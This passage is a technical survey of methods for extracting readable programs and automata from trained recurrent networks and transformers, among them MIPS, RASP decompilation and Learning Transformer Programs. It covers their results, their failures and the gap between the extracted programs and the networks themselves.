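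The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds from each network trained on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of test languages. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. In 36 cases the method extracted an automaton for exactly the language the network had been trained on. In one case it stopped too early, at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. The older method of Omlin and Giles, given 1,000 seconds, did not produce a complete automaton for any of the networks in the comparison, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

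The counterexamples also exposed faults in networks that had passed every test. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, was 100% accurate on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds the method found that it accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which has an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Extraction still failed on this network. The last automaton had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

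Two other networks had learned to recognise balanced parentheses from about 44,600 strings, again with perfect training accuracy. No finite automaton can recognise this language at every nesting depth, because it would need a separate state for each number of open brackets. Each extracted automaton was therefore correct only up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. Extraction reached a depth of eight with the region model, but only two or three with random sampling. The next-to-last counterexample for one network was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. Weiss and colleagues call such faults "annoyingly frequent" in networks with perfect scores on large test sets. Trying to extract a program can therefore be worthwhile even when it fails, because it searches for errors more effectively than random testing.

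### Finding a small network

An automaton lists its transitions one by one. That works for two input symbols, but an automaton for a network that adds up integers would need an entry for every total the network might reach. A formula such as "new total = old total + input" covers them all. MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis, looks for such formulas. It takes a task defined by numerical examples and produces Python code without a human inspecting the network.

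MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can learn the task, since a small network has less room for needless complexity. Both the update function $f$ and the output function $g$ are small feedforward networks. Michaud and colleagues rank about 75 million possible architectures, preferring first fewer layers in $g$, then fewer layers in $f$, then a smaller hidden state, and finally narrower layers. Starting from the simplest architectures, MIPS moves through the ranking in growing jumps until training yields a network with perfect accuracy on a test batch. It then runs a binary search below that point for a smaller network that also succeeds.

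The resulting sizes often make sense. To output the number that appeared $k$ steps earlier, a network must store the current number and the previous $k$, and the search found networks with exactly $k + 1$ hidden numbers. For the parity of all bits so far, it found a network with one hidden number and two relu units in $f$, the same shape as the parity network of the previous section. But the ranking does not always put the simplest network first. For the parity of just the last two bits, it ranked one hidden number above two, even though this required a layer 229 units wide.

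"Perfect accuracy" here means that the network's outputs are correct after rounding. The network for bitwise OR has no relu units, so it can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, which cannot represent OR exactly. The closest fit gives 0.25 for two zeros, 0.75 for a zero and a one, and 1.25 for two ones, which round to the correct 0, 1 and 1. An error of 0.25 on every input gives a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 0.25^2) \approx 0.0303$, which matches the loss that Michaud and colleagues report. The extracted program outputs 0 and 1, so it matches the network's outputs only after they are rounded.

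### Simplifying the weights

The weights of even a small trained network look random, partly because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Suppose the update is linear, $h_i = W h_{i-1} + V x_i + b$, and the output function reads the hidden state through a matrix $U$. For any invertible matrix $A$, we can replace the hidden state $h$ by $Ah$ and compensate in the weights:

$$W' = AWA^{-1}, \quad V' = AV, \quad b' = Ab, \quad U' = UA^{-1}.$$

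The output stays the same because $U'(Ah) = Uh$. MIPS uses this freedom to find weights that are easier to read. It applies five steps, which Michaud and colleagues call normalizers, always in the same order:

1. Whitening rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. Its only purpose is to make the next calculation numerically stable.
2. The Jordan form makes the hidden numbers as independent of each other as possible. Ideally $W$ becomes diagonal, so that each hidden number depends only on its own previous value. Some matrices do not allow this, including those that pass each number along to the next position in a queue. The Jordan form then also has ones just above the diagonal.
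3. The Toeplitz step uses the freedom that remains within each block of the Jordan form to simplify $V$, so that the input enters the hidden state in as few places as possible.
4. De-biasing removes constants from the hidden state if later steps ignore them, and adjusts the output to compensate.
5. Quantization rounds every weight within 0.01 of an integer to that integer.

The Jordan step has to allow for imperfect training. Consider the matrix

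$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ \delta & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $\delta = 0$, this is a queue of length two, already in Jordan form. If $\delta = 0.0001$, the exact Jordan form is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.01 and −0.01, and the queue is no longer visible. Since training almost never produces an exact zero, MIPS treats small enough values of $\delta$ as zero when it chooses the transformation.

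The changes of coordinates in the first three steps preserve the network's function, apart from floating-point error. Rounding does change it, as the parity example showed. De-biasing can also change it slightly, because MIPS treats a direction with a small effect on later steps (a singular value below 0.1) as having none. Michaud and colleagues do not bound the combined effect of these changes on long inputs.

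The normalizers greatly simplified the program extracted from a network that outputs the sum of the last five numbers. Without them, the program has five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and one of its update rules is $b - c - d - e + x + 480$. With them, the first variable takes the new input, each of the others takes its neighbour's old value, and the output is the sum of all five. Both programs are correct, but only the second can be understood at a glance. In the preprint, Michaud and colleagues credit the Jordan step with simplifying the recurrent part, the Toeplitz and de-biasing steps with reducing the number of terms, and quantization with making every variable an integer.

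### From hidden states to a formula

MIPS next runs the network on its training data and records every hidden state. It looks in these states for either tight clusters, which represent combinations of bits, or a regular grid, which represents integers.

The network that adds binary numbers has a hidden state of two numbers, so each state is a point on a plane. About 10,000 recorded points form four tight clusters. The clusters encode two bits, the current output digit and the carry. MIPS tries all $4! = 24$ ways to assign the pairs of bits to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

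Integers form a grid, or lattice, that is usually slanted and stretched. Michaud and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with hidden states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The distances between these points are 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6. Their greatest common divisor is 1.5, so that is the spacing of the lattice. Subtracting 1.5 from 1.7 leaves an offset of 0.2, and each state has the form

$$h = 1.5k + 0.2, \qquad k = 1, 2, 4, 5.$$

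The value $k = 3$, which would correspond to a hidden state of 4.7, never occurred in the data, but MIPS can still infer that this state belongs to the lattice.

Real hidden states are noisy, which is a problem for Euclid's algorithm, the usual way to find a greatest common divisor. It divides one number by the other and repeats with the remainder until the remainder is zero. If noise turns the distances 4.5 and 1.5 into 4.52 and 1.49, the first remainder is 0.05, which is only noise, and continuing would give a meaningless spacing of 0.01. MIPS therefore stops once the remainder falls below a threshold. It tries a range of thresholds and keeps the lattice that describes the data most compactly, counting both the integers and the leftover errors.

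In more dimensions, MIPS applies the same idea to areas or volumes. In a plane, the area of any parallelogram with its corners on the lattice is a whole multiple of the smallest cell's area. The greatest common divisor of many such areas therefore gives the area of the smallest cell, and the same sequence of divisions, applied to the edges, gives its sides. If the update is linear, MIPS can read the lattice directions more directly from the weights, as the largest of the vectors $V, WV, W^2V, \dots$. When the task is to sum the last two numbers, only $V$ and $WV$ differ noticeably from zero.

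Once each hidden state is labeled with bits or integers, $f$ and $g$ become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce them. For bits, it can always write a formula that lists every case in which the result is 1. If the result depends only on how many inputs are 1, MIPS also writes a formula based on their sum. It then picks the shortest candidate. For integers, it first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients. If that fails, it runs a brute-force search over expressions of up to six symbols, built from operations such as addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value, and tests them against 100 data points. MIPS then inserts the formulas into a Python loop.

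For binary addition, the result is the method taught in school. The program reads the digits $s_i$ and $t_i$ from right to left, starting with a carry $b$ of 0. In each column, it outputs 1 if an odd number of $b$, $s_i$ and $t_i$ are 1, and sets the new carry to 1 if $b + s_i + t_i > 1$. Here is how it adds 3 (binary 011) and 1 (binary 001):

| Column, from the right | Carry in | Digit of 3 | Digit of 1 | Output | Carry out |
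|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output, read from left to right, is 100, which is 4 in binary. The network has to store the output digit as well as the carry because $g$ takes only the hidden state as input, so there are four clusters instead of the two needed for the carry alone.

Other extracted programs are correct but odd. The program for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus the result. The offset and the direction of counting come from the lattice, which has no natural zero. The program for bitwise AND updates one of its variables with a six-clause formula that refers to the previous state, although checking whether both digits are 1 would be enough.

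### Results on 62 tasks

The benchmark has 62 tasks, including arithmetic in several number bases, parity, sums over recent inputs and simple simulations of moving bodies. MIPS produced a program with 100% accuracy for 32 of them. Michaud and colleagues discarded any task that the networks failed to learn with perfect accuracy, so the result measures how often extraction works once a network has learned the task.

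Michaud and colleagues list which part of MIPS each task called for, and the success rates differ greatly:

| How MIPS looks for the formula | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean formulas | 15 | 10 |
| Brute-force search | 27 | 5 |
| No suitable method | 2 | 0 |

More than half of the tasks MIPS solved are linear, such as repeating an earlier number or adding up recent ones. For these, the network computes a linear function and MIPS reads off its coefficients. MIPS solved fewer than one in five of the nonlinear integer tasks, where extraction would be most useful.

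For comparison, Michaud and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024, which solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, including binary addition, but failed on 11 that GPT-4 Turbo solved, including finding the largest number seen so far. MIPS had much more data, training its networks on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps, while GPT-4 Turbo saw a pair of ten-item lists and had three attempts. GPT-4 Turbo found the sum of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not of the last two or three, so luck probably affected its score. Michaud and colleagues said that they were testing whether the approaches complement each other and that the benchmark could never show MIPS to be better than language models.

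The comparison is now out of date. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) describes language models as powerful tools for writing programs from input–output examples, a field that once relied on searches through small, specially designed languages. *DatalogBench* (2026) compared language models with symbolic tools on a separate task, writing programs in the query language Datalog. Claude Opus 5, given a written description and one example, had the best result, at 75.7% correct. Symbolic tools that learn from examples reached at most 36.0%, under rules that favoured them. A current language model is the obvious first choice for a user who only wants a program. But MIPS was built to find out how a trained network works, and a program written by a different model is not evidence of that.

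### Why extraction failed

Michaud and colleagues identify two main reasons for failure. The first is noise in the lookup table. In one task, the network must output the absolute value of the current number minus the absolute value of the previous one. Its hidden states lie close to a lattice, but noise and nonlinearity in the network put wrong integers in a few table entries. A person can still see the pattern in the table, but the brute-force search rejects the correct formula because it accepts only formulas that fit all its data points, including the wrong entries. Michaud and colleagues suggest training on a smaller range of numbers.

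The other reason is that some networks do not store their information in discrete form. This happened when the task was to output the most frequent number so far. A network can track which number is ahead with a continuous quantity, so there are no clusters or lattice points to find. MIPS found no program even for lists of zeros and ones, where the network has only a single hidden number. Michaud and colleagues think MIPS would need floating-point variables to handle such cases.

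The limits of the search probably explain some of the other failures. One is the task of finding the largest number seen so far. The network has only one hidden number and two relu units, and its test error is zero, but the usual formula for the maximum of two numbers, $(a + b + |a - b|)/2$, is longer than six symbols and needs a division that the search does not include. On Boolean tasks, the limit is the number of possible labellings. MIPS solved the parity of the last three bits, which requires eight clusters and $8! = 40{,}320$ labellings, but failed on the parity of the last four bits, which requires 16 clusters and about 21 trillion. A better search could fix problems like these without any change to the networks.

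### The Dafny proof of the adder

Michaud and colleagues verified one of the 32 programs, the binary adder, using Dafny. They translated the Python code into Dafny by hand and added a specification and the hints Dafny needs about the loop. Dafny then checked the proof automatically.

They describe the result as showing that the program "correctly adds any binary numbers", but the theorem in their appendix is narrower. It requires both inputs to have exactly ten digits, and it compares the output with Dafny's built-in addition of ten-bit numbers, which discards any carry out of the last column. With the rightmost digit numbered 0, the theorem is that for all ten-digit inputs $s$ and $t$, the output $y$ satisfies

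$$\sum_{i=0}^{9} y_i 2^i = \left(\sum_{i=0}^{9} s_i 2^i + \sum_{i=0}^{9} t_i 2^i\right) \bmod 1024.$$

For example, 1023 + 1 gives 0. Running the program on every pair in this small domain would have established the same thing.

The method does work for numbers of any length, and the proof is short. Let $b_i$ be the carry into column $i$. In each column, the program's two rules ensure that $s_i + t_i + b_i = y_i + 2b_{i+1}$. It follows by induction that after $n$ columns

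$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} y_i 2^i + b_n 2^n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (s_i + t_i)\, 2^i.$$

Both sides are zero before the first column, and each new column adds the same amount to both, so the output digits and the final carry together always give the correct sum. The Python program's loop runs exactly ten times, so to use this result an engineer would have to make it run for the length of the input. Dafny could check this general version too, since its proofs are not restricted to a fixed length.

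Neither theorem is about the network N. The Dafny proof shows that P meets S for ten-digit inputs, but the only evidence that N does too is its perfect score on a sample.

### Later work on recurrent networks

Some researchers have since moved on to transformers, as in *Weights to Code* (2026) and *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). Work on recurrent networks has helped explain why extraction works, extended it to new kinds of data, and produced much stronger proofs.

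In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 100 hidden units to compute parity, using all strings of up to ten digits, and extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data. At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a tree with a separate branch for each training string, in effect memorising the data. Around the time the training error reached zero, the states began to merge, until only a finite machine remained and the network became accurate on far longer strings, with lengths tested up to 10,000.

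They attribute this to the network's outputs varying smoothly with its hidden states. If two nearby states should lead to the same outputs, moving them together is sometimes the fastest way to reduce the error. In their theory, two states can merge only if they require the same output after every possible continuation, and merging also needs enough data and small initial weights. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment met the first condition. Merging helps explain why MIPS found tight clusters in so many networks. Exactly equal hidden states will always lead to the same outputs given the same later inputs, but states that are only very close may eventually lead to different ones, as the slow drift in the parity network shows.

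Other work handles inputs that are not drawn from a short list of symbols. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extracts automata whose alphabets can be infinite, so the inputs can be lists of floating-point numbers. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses automata with a few registers, each of which can store an earlier input for later comparison. One example accepts a series of share prices if each peak is higher than the previous peak and each trough is higher than the previous trough. A plain finite automaton cannot do this because it cannot store an arbitrary price.

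Hong and colleagues use the network only to label examples, so their method also works on transformers. They fit a register automaton to the labels and compare it with the network on fresh samples. Where the two agree, an exact algorithm checks whether a small change to the input could alter the automaton's output. If it could, they try the altered input on the network. If the network's output also changes, they have found a real weakness in the network. Otherwise, they refine the automaton. Their proofs are exact for the automaton, but for the network they offer a statistical guarantee, which holds with high confidence for inputs drawn from a chosen distribution.

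Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, proved the most about extracted machines. Each of their networks controls a head that moves around an unlimited grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time, much as a person does long multiplication on squared paper. The network therefore does not have to hold a whole calculation in memory. The training data record every symbol a hand-written program read or wrote and every move it made while doing the task, but not its internal states. This is much more information than MIPS receives, and someone must already know a correct algorithm to provide it.

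With this help, the networks learned binary addition from 25 recordings with numbers of at most three digits, and some then correctly added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest that Papazov and colleagues tested. The successful decimal networks got every step right when adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up entirely of nines, which takes about 50 million steps. Another network, with 4,335 parameters, learned from 75 recordings to simulate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, from a description written on the grid. It worked on all five machines that were absent from its training data.

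Papazov and colleagues extract a state machine by recording hidden states and linking those that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. Each linked group becomes a state, and the method merges groups until every state has at most one successor for each symbol. If merging leads to a contradiction, the method halves $\varepsilon$ and starts again. They also trained a variant in which the weights are probabilities. A penalty pushes these probabilities towards 0 and 1, and the extracted machine takes the most likely transition.

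They then give eight proofs that extracted machines do exactly what the hand-written programs do on inputs of every length. The proofs cover binary and decimal addition and multiplication, and the simulation of Turing machines. Like the parity proof, each one relates the states of the extracted machine to phases of the original program. The proof for binary multiplication uses 67 phases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified them, using software to check the finite tables of transitions.

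Testing could not have replaced these proofs. Papazov and colleagues show that, as with C-RASP programs, no algorithm can compute a safe test length for two such machines. They also build faulty machines for binary addition and multiplication that handle every input within the training lengths correctly but stop too early on longer ones. The faulty adder needs only 14 states, compared with 11 for the correct one. Most of the larger networks were big enough to learn the faulty versions but instead learned rules that still worked at the longest lengths tested, for reasons not yet fully understood.

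The step from the extracted machine to the network still depends on assumptions. In the variant with probabilities, the hidden state should be a list with a one in the position of the current state and zeros elsewhere. In practice a little of the total leaks into other positions. Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for a limit on the total deviation from the ideal list, $\rho$ for the largest rounding error in any score, and $\mu$ for the smallest lead that the correct action ever has over its rivals when the hidden state is ideal. Papazov and colleagues prove that the network and the extracted machine act identically on every valid input if

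$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho,$$

provided that the limit $\varepsilon$ holds at every step of every valid run. They support this condition with experiments but do not prove it for their trained networks. It is a demanding condition, because small leaks can accumulate. In one network, the unwanted probabilities fell to about $10^{-7}$, and leaks of that size could in the worst case add up to a wrong action after several million steps. For the other type of network, they assume that no further run will ever change the extracted machine. In one test the machine stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, which is good evidence but doesn't rule out a change on some longer input.

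## Turning transformers into readable programs

The methods for recurrent networks search the hidden state for structure. A transformer has no such state and processes all positions at once, so a program extracted from it needs operations that work on whole sequences. RASP is a programming language with such operations. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, introduced it in 2021 as a model of what transformers can compute.

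### RASP on a short string

A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. Programs build new variables with three operations:

- *Select* compares every position with every other position by a stated rule and records which pairs match.
- *Aggregate* gives each position the average of some variable over the positions it selected. If it selected only one, this copies the value found there.
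- An *element-wise function* computes a new value at each position from the values already stored at that position.

Select and aggregate together do the work of an attention head, and element-wise functions do the work of an MLP layer. The following program marks every letter that repeats the letter before it:

```
before   = select(other position == this position - 1)
previous = aggregate(before, letter)
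repeat   = (previous == letter)
```

On the string "abba" it runs as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | a | b | b | a |
| Position selected | none | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Previous | none | a | b | b |
| Repeat | no | no | yes | no |

The same three lines work for a string of any length. Averaging matters when a position selects several others, and transformers can use it to count. Suppose each position selects itself and everything before it, and aggregates a variable that is 1 for "a" and 0 for "b". The result on "abba" is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, the share of a's so far.

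### An exact translation

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, gives a method for getting such programs out of transformers trained in the ordinary way. Its dialect, decompiled RASP or D-RASP, stays close to what a trained transformer does. Each variable holds a vector at every position. Two variables come ready-made: $t_i$ has a 1 in the entry for the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $p_i$ does the same for the position itself. Select produces a score instead of a yes or no:

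$$\alpha(i,s) = q_i^\top A\, k_s$$

Here $q$ and $k$ are two variables and $A$ is a matrix written into the program. Aggregate adds up the scores from one or more selects, turns them into proportions, and uses these to mix the contents of the positions up to $i$, as an attention head does. Element-wise functions can compute anything. The last operation, project, multiplies a variable by a matrix to score every possible next token.

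The main theorem concerns transformers built like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Layer normalization becomes linear if a constant replaces the standard deviation. If making this replacement in every layer normalization leaves the results exactly the same, then a D-RASP program with the same input–output map as the transformer exists and can be computed directly from the weights.

The proof works through the layers one at a time. At the input, the transformer's vector at position $i$ is $y_i = E t_i + P p_i$, where the columns of $E$ and $P$ are the learned vectors for tokens and positions. An attention head with matrices $Q$ and $K$ scores position $s$ for position $i$ as $y_i^\top Q^\top K y_s$. Multiplying this out gives four terms:

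$$t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_s + t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_s + p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_s + p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_s$$

Each term is one select. The matrix $E^\top Q^\top K E$, for example, is a table with a row and a column for every token, and its entries give how strongly one token attends to another. If the resulting proportions are $a_{is}$, the head's output is

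$$\sum_s a_{is} V y_s = VE \sum_s a_{is}\, t_s + VP \sum_s a_{is}\, p_s,$$

and the two sums on the right are two aggregates. The MLP becomes an element-wise function that reassembles the transformer's vector from the variables and applies the original MLP to it. After each layer the transformer's vector is still a linear combination of the program's variables, so the same expansion works for the next layer. At the top, the output matrix turns into project operations.

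This rewriting is useful because it replaces hidden vectors with tables indexed by tokens, which a person can read. The individual entries of a 256-number vector usually mean nothing on their own. The program's length depends only on the number of layers and heads, not on the width of the vectors.

The length of an exact translation grows steeply with the number of heads and layers. Every head makes a new version of every variable that reaches it, and every head in the next layer then needs a select for each pair of variables. By Huang and colleagues' formula, the exact translation of a transformer with four heads per layer has 38 lines if there is one layer and 331,700 if there are four. Their method also splits each MLP into separate functions of one variable each, which are easier to interpret but lengthen the starting programs to 56 and 16,201,616 lines. In the larger program, the number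 of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200 and 2,000, so the four heads of the last layer need $4 \times 2{,}000^2$ selects, or 16 million.

### Cutting the program down

Most of those lines have no effect on the answer. Huang and colleagues find the ones that do through causal intervention, replacing a connection with a constant and checking whether the outputs change. Testing 16 million lines individually would be impractical, so they never write out the full program. They first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs, then the separate paths that information can take through them, and finally individual selects.

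Each connection has a trainable gate, and training minimizes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{pruned}) + \lambda \times \text{expected number of connections kept}.$$

The first term measures how far the pruned model's output probabilities are from the original's. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter but less faithful program. The same training also finds the constants that replace the division in each layer normalization. The researchers try many values of $\lambda$ and keep the shortest program whose match accuracy is at least 0.9.

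They then try to replace the surviving matrices and functions with primitives, which are named operations from a small library. For matrices, the library includes "the same token", "the previous position" and "all positions equally". For element-wise functions, it includes leaving the input alone and "harden", which puts a 1 at the largest entry and 0 everywhere else. They keep a replacement if match accuracy remains high enough. If no primitive fits a matrix, further training pushes its entries towards zero and towards whole numbers.

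Primitives replaced 34% of the selects in the published programs, 30% of the projects and 19% of the element-wise functions. Most of the matrices are therefore still tables of fitted numbers, and about four in five of the element-wise functions are still small neural networks, which people interpret by feeding in sample inputs and looking at the outputs. A D-RASP program is often less explicit than the word "program" suggests, and verifying one would require dealing with the networks left inside it.

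### Three extracted programs

In the most-frequent-letter task, the network receives a string of letters between a start marker and a separator and must output the letter that appears most often. The extracted program has three lines. It averages the token variable over all positions so far, which gives each token's share. It then copies only the letters' shares to the output scores and picks the letter with the highest score. For the string "aba" with its two markers, the shares are 2/5 for "a" and 1/5 each for "b", the start marker and the separator, so the program outputs "a".

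In exact arithmetic, this program is correct at every length, provided one letter has the highest count, because dividing all the counts by the same length doesn't change their order. The one-layer network it was extracted from got 1.6% of the test strings of 101 to 150 letters wrong, and the match accuracy between the program and the network is 0.99. As with the rounded parity network, P meets S but does not equal N.

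*Copying a string without repeats.* The network sees a list of different numbers and must write it out again. The program first records, at each position, which token came just before it. Then it looks for an earlier position whose recorded token equals the current one, and outputs the token it finds there. With the list 7, 3, 9 it proceeds like this:

| Current token | Looks for the token that followed | Finds | Output |
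|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | the start marker | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | the separator | end marker |

In the last row, the match isn't a number, and a constant bias towards the end marker makes the program stop. This two-step lookup is called an induction head, and researchers had already found it in language models by hand. The pipeline produced it automatically, using primitives throughout, with a match accuracy of 0.94.

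One task uses strings of brackets nested up to four deep, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. At each point, the network must report which symbols may come next. The program computes the shares of "a", "b" and the start marker, applies one element-wise function, and reads off the answer. The function allows "a" when fewer than four brackets are open, "b" when at least one is open, and the end of the string when none are open.

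Shares alone don't reveal how many brackets are open, but every string has exactly one start marker, so its share is one divided by the length so far. Dividing by it recovers the count:

$$\text{open brackets} = \frac{\text{share of a} - \text{share of b}}{\text{share of start marker}}$$

After "aab" the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so one bracket is open, and both "a" and "b" may follow. The match accuracy is 0.99, but no primitive fitted the element-wise function, so Huang and colleagues inferred the rule from the function's behaviour on samples. The data also contain only valid strings. After "ba" the shares are equal, and the rule would allow the string to end even though it began with a closing bracket. Any claim about this program would have to exclude such inputs from its declared domain.

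### Which networks could be decompiled

The networks had one, two or four layers. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150, because researchers had conjectured that transformers can handle longer inputs on exactly the tasks with short RASP programs. For each task they kept the network that did best on long inputs, and for some tasks they kept a few others.

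| Kind of task | Handled longer inputs? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeats. The method failed on five formal languages where the transformers did generalize, each time because match accuracy collapsed when a linear function replaced layer normalization. One of the five was brackets nested up to three deep, although the method succeeded at depths two, four and twelve.

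When decompilation worked, it often made the program much shorter. The 56-line and 16,201,616-line translations for the task of finding the most frequent letter both shrank to the same three lines. The networks that failed on long inputs generally stayed dense even when the researchers left layer normalization alone, possibly because they behave erratically on long inputs in ways no short program could imitate. To test this, the researchers took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and required the programs to match them only up to that length. Three of the six became decompilable, so erratic behaviour on long inputs explains only some of the failures.

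The link between generalizing and being decompilable is strong but has exceptions. When training was repeated with ten random seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, 56 of the 80 networks could be decompiled. On the task of copying strings in which every pair of neighbouring tokens is unique, all ten networks handled long inputs, but only seven could be decompiled. On the task of computing three interleaved majority votes, none of the ten reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs, but two could still be decompiled.

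Different programs can also compute the same function. In the network trained to copy strings with unique pairs, an early checkpoint found the next token by adding two separate comparisons. After further training, the network combined three neighbouring tokens into one joint representation and compared those representations instead, with no gain in accuracy. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, deliberately created such a case by writing six RASP algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and building each into transformers. Four of the algorithms use sorting and two use counting. Comparing outputs could not show which algorithm a given network used. Pruning by intervention gives some evidence, because it keeps only the parts that the network's answers depend on.

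### Where exactness is lost

The theorem proves that N equals a program of up to millions of lines. What people read is a different program, and each step from one to the other gives up some exactness:

- *Layer normalization.* The theorem assumes that a linear function gives exactly the same results. In practice the researchers fit one, and count the assumption as satisfied if match accuracy stays at 0.9 or above.
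- *Pruning* replaces signals that do vary with constants.
- Splitting an MLP replaces one function of several variables with a sum of newly fitted functions of one variable each.
- Primitives and rounding replace the fitted numbers with tidier ones.

Most of the loss comes early. Match accuracy averaged 93% across the decompiled models after the linear replacement and the first pruning pass, and 95% at the end. Individual programs can still get worse late in the process. Introducing primitives lowered match accuracy from 0.92 to 0.80 for one network on the interleaved majority task, and from 0.94 to 0.86 for one counting network, so both ended below the threshold for success. The measure is strict in that a single differing token makes the whole string a mismatch. But a score of 0.9 still allows the program and the network to disagree on one string in ten, so a proof about the short program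 does not transfer to the network.

The paper also proves that D-RASP programs that don't use positions, with rounding and suitably restricted weights, compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP programs. Tools that check C-RASP programs could therefore, in principle, be applied to some extracted programs. No algorithm can decide in general whether two C-RASP programs are equivalent, and the same is true of this class of D-RASP programs.

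### Transformers built to become code

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) instead modifies the transformer architecture so that a trained network can be automatically converted into a discrete program. Layers pass information as separate named variables instead of one shared vector. Each attention head learns which variables to read and a rule for matching them. Some heads copy a value from a single matching position, and others count the matches. The MLPs act as lookup tables. A final classifier adds up weighted evidence for each possible answer.

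To make these discrete choices trainable, each head reads a weighted mixture of the candidate variables during training. Gradually lowering a setting called the temperature concentrates the weight on one candidate, and at the end the network keeps only the candidate with the most weight. The resulting Python should compute what the final discrete network computes, which largely removes the gap between N and P that is a problem for decompilation. But training is harder. *Learning Transformer Programs* reported that such networks struggle with longer inputs, that their modules may be less expressive than ordinary ones, and that the programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive".

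Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, measured that cost by training 2,160 of these networks on nine tasks. Earlier studies had scored each output token separately. Lee and colleagues also counted how often the whole answer was right:

| Task | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing a list | 99.96% | 99.79% |
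| Ranking values by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

These are the best networks for each task, and the addition problems involve numbers of only one or two digits. With different training data and more attention heads, accuracy on addition rose to 76.30%. Much of the lost accuracy came from forcing the choices to become discrete. At one point in training, an addition network that still used mixtures got 90.50% of answers right, but the program extracted from it then got 14.16%. By the end of the run, the network's accuracy had fallen to 56.12%.

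Having code made it possible to find and repair a fault in one program, which counts how often each value occurs in a list. The program was perfect on its test set, but an SMT solver found that it answered 6 for a list of seven 4s. The code showed that the program counted all seven correctly but could not output 7, because no training example had needed that answer. A second network of the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, about one in 8,000, which a random test can easily miss. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks. All five were correct on all 335,922 inputs, which proves them correct for lists of up to seven values drawn from six symbols.

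The solver was practical only for short inputs. For a related counting task, it took about 100 minutes to check inputs of total length seven and did not finish length eight in eight hours, so the researchers instead ran the program on every input of total length eight.

Readable code was also not always understandable. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program for ranking values by frequency should answer 4, 3, 1 but answers 4, 4, 1. For second place, the rest of the program scores 3 slightly higher (15.894) than 4 (15.797). One operation then correctly counts four 4s, but the learned weights on that count subtract 8.584 from the score for 3 and only 1.445 from the score for 4, so the program answers 4 again. This arithmetic is easy to follow, but it does not explain the full ranking algorithm, which is spread over more than 2,000 lines and 96 attention and MLP components and which Lee and colleagues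 did not recover.

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) modifies the design to reduce the loss in performance, partly by making the transition from mixtures to discrete choices smoother. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented these changes and tested them on frequency ranking, token accuracy averaged 65.0% over five seeds, compared with 81.8% without them. This is weak evidence against the method because it comes from one task and a reimplementation, but it suggests that the gains are hard to reproduce.

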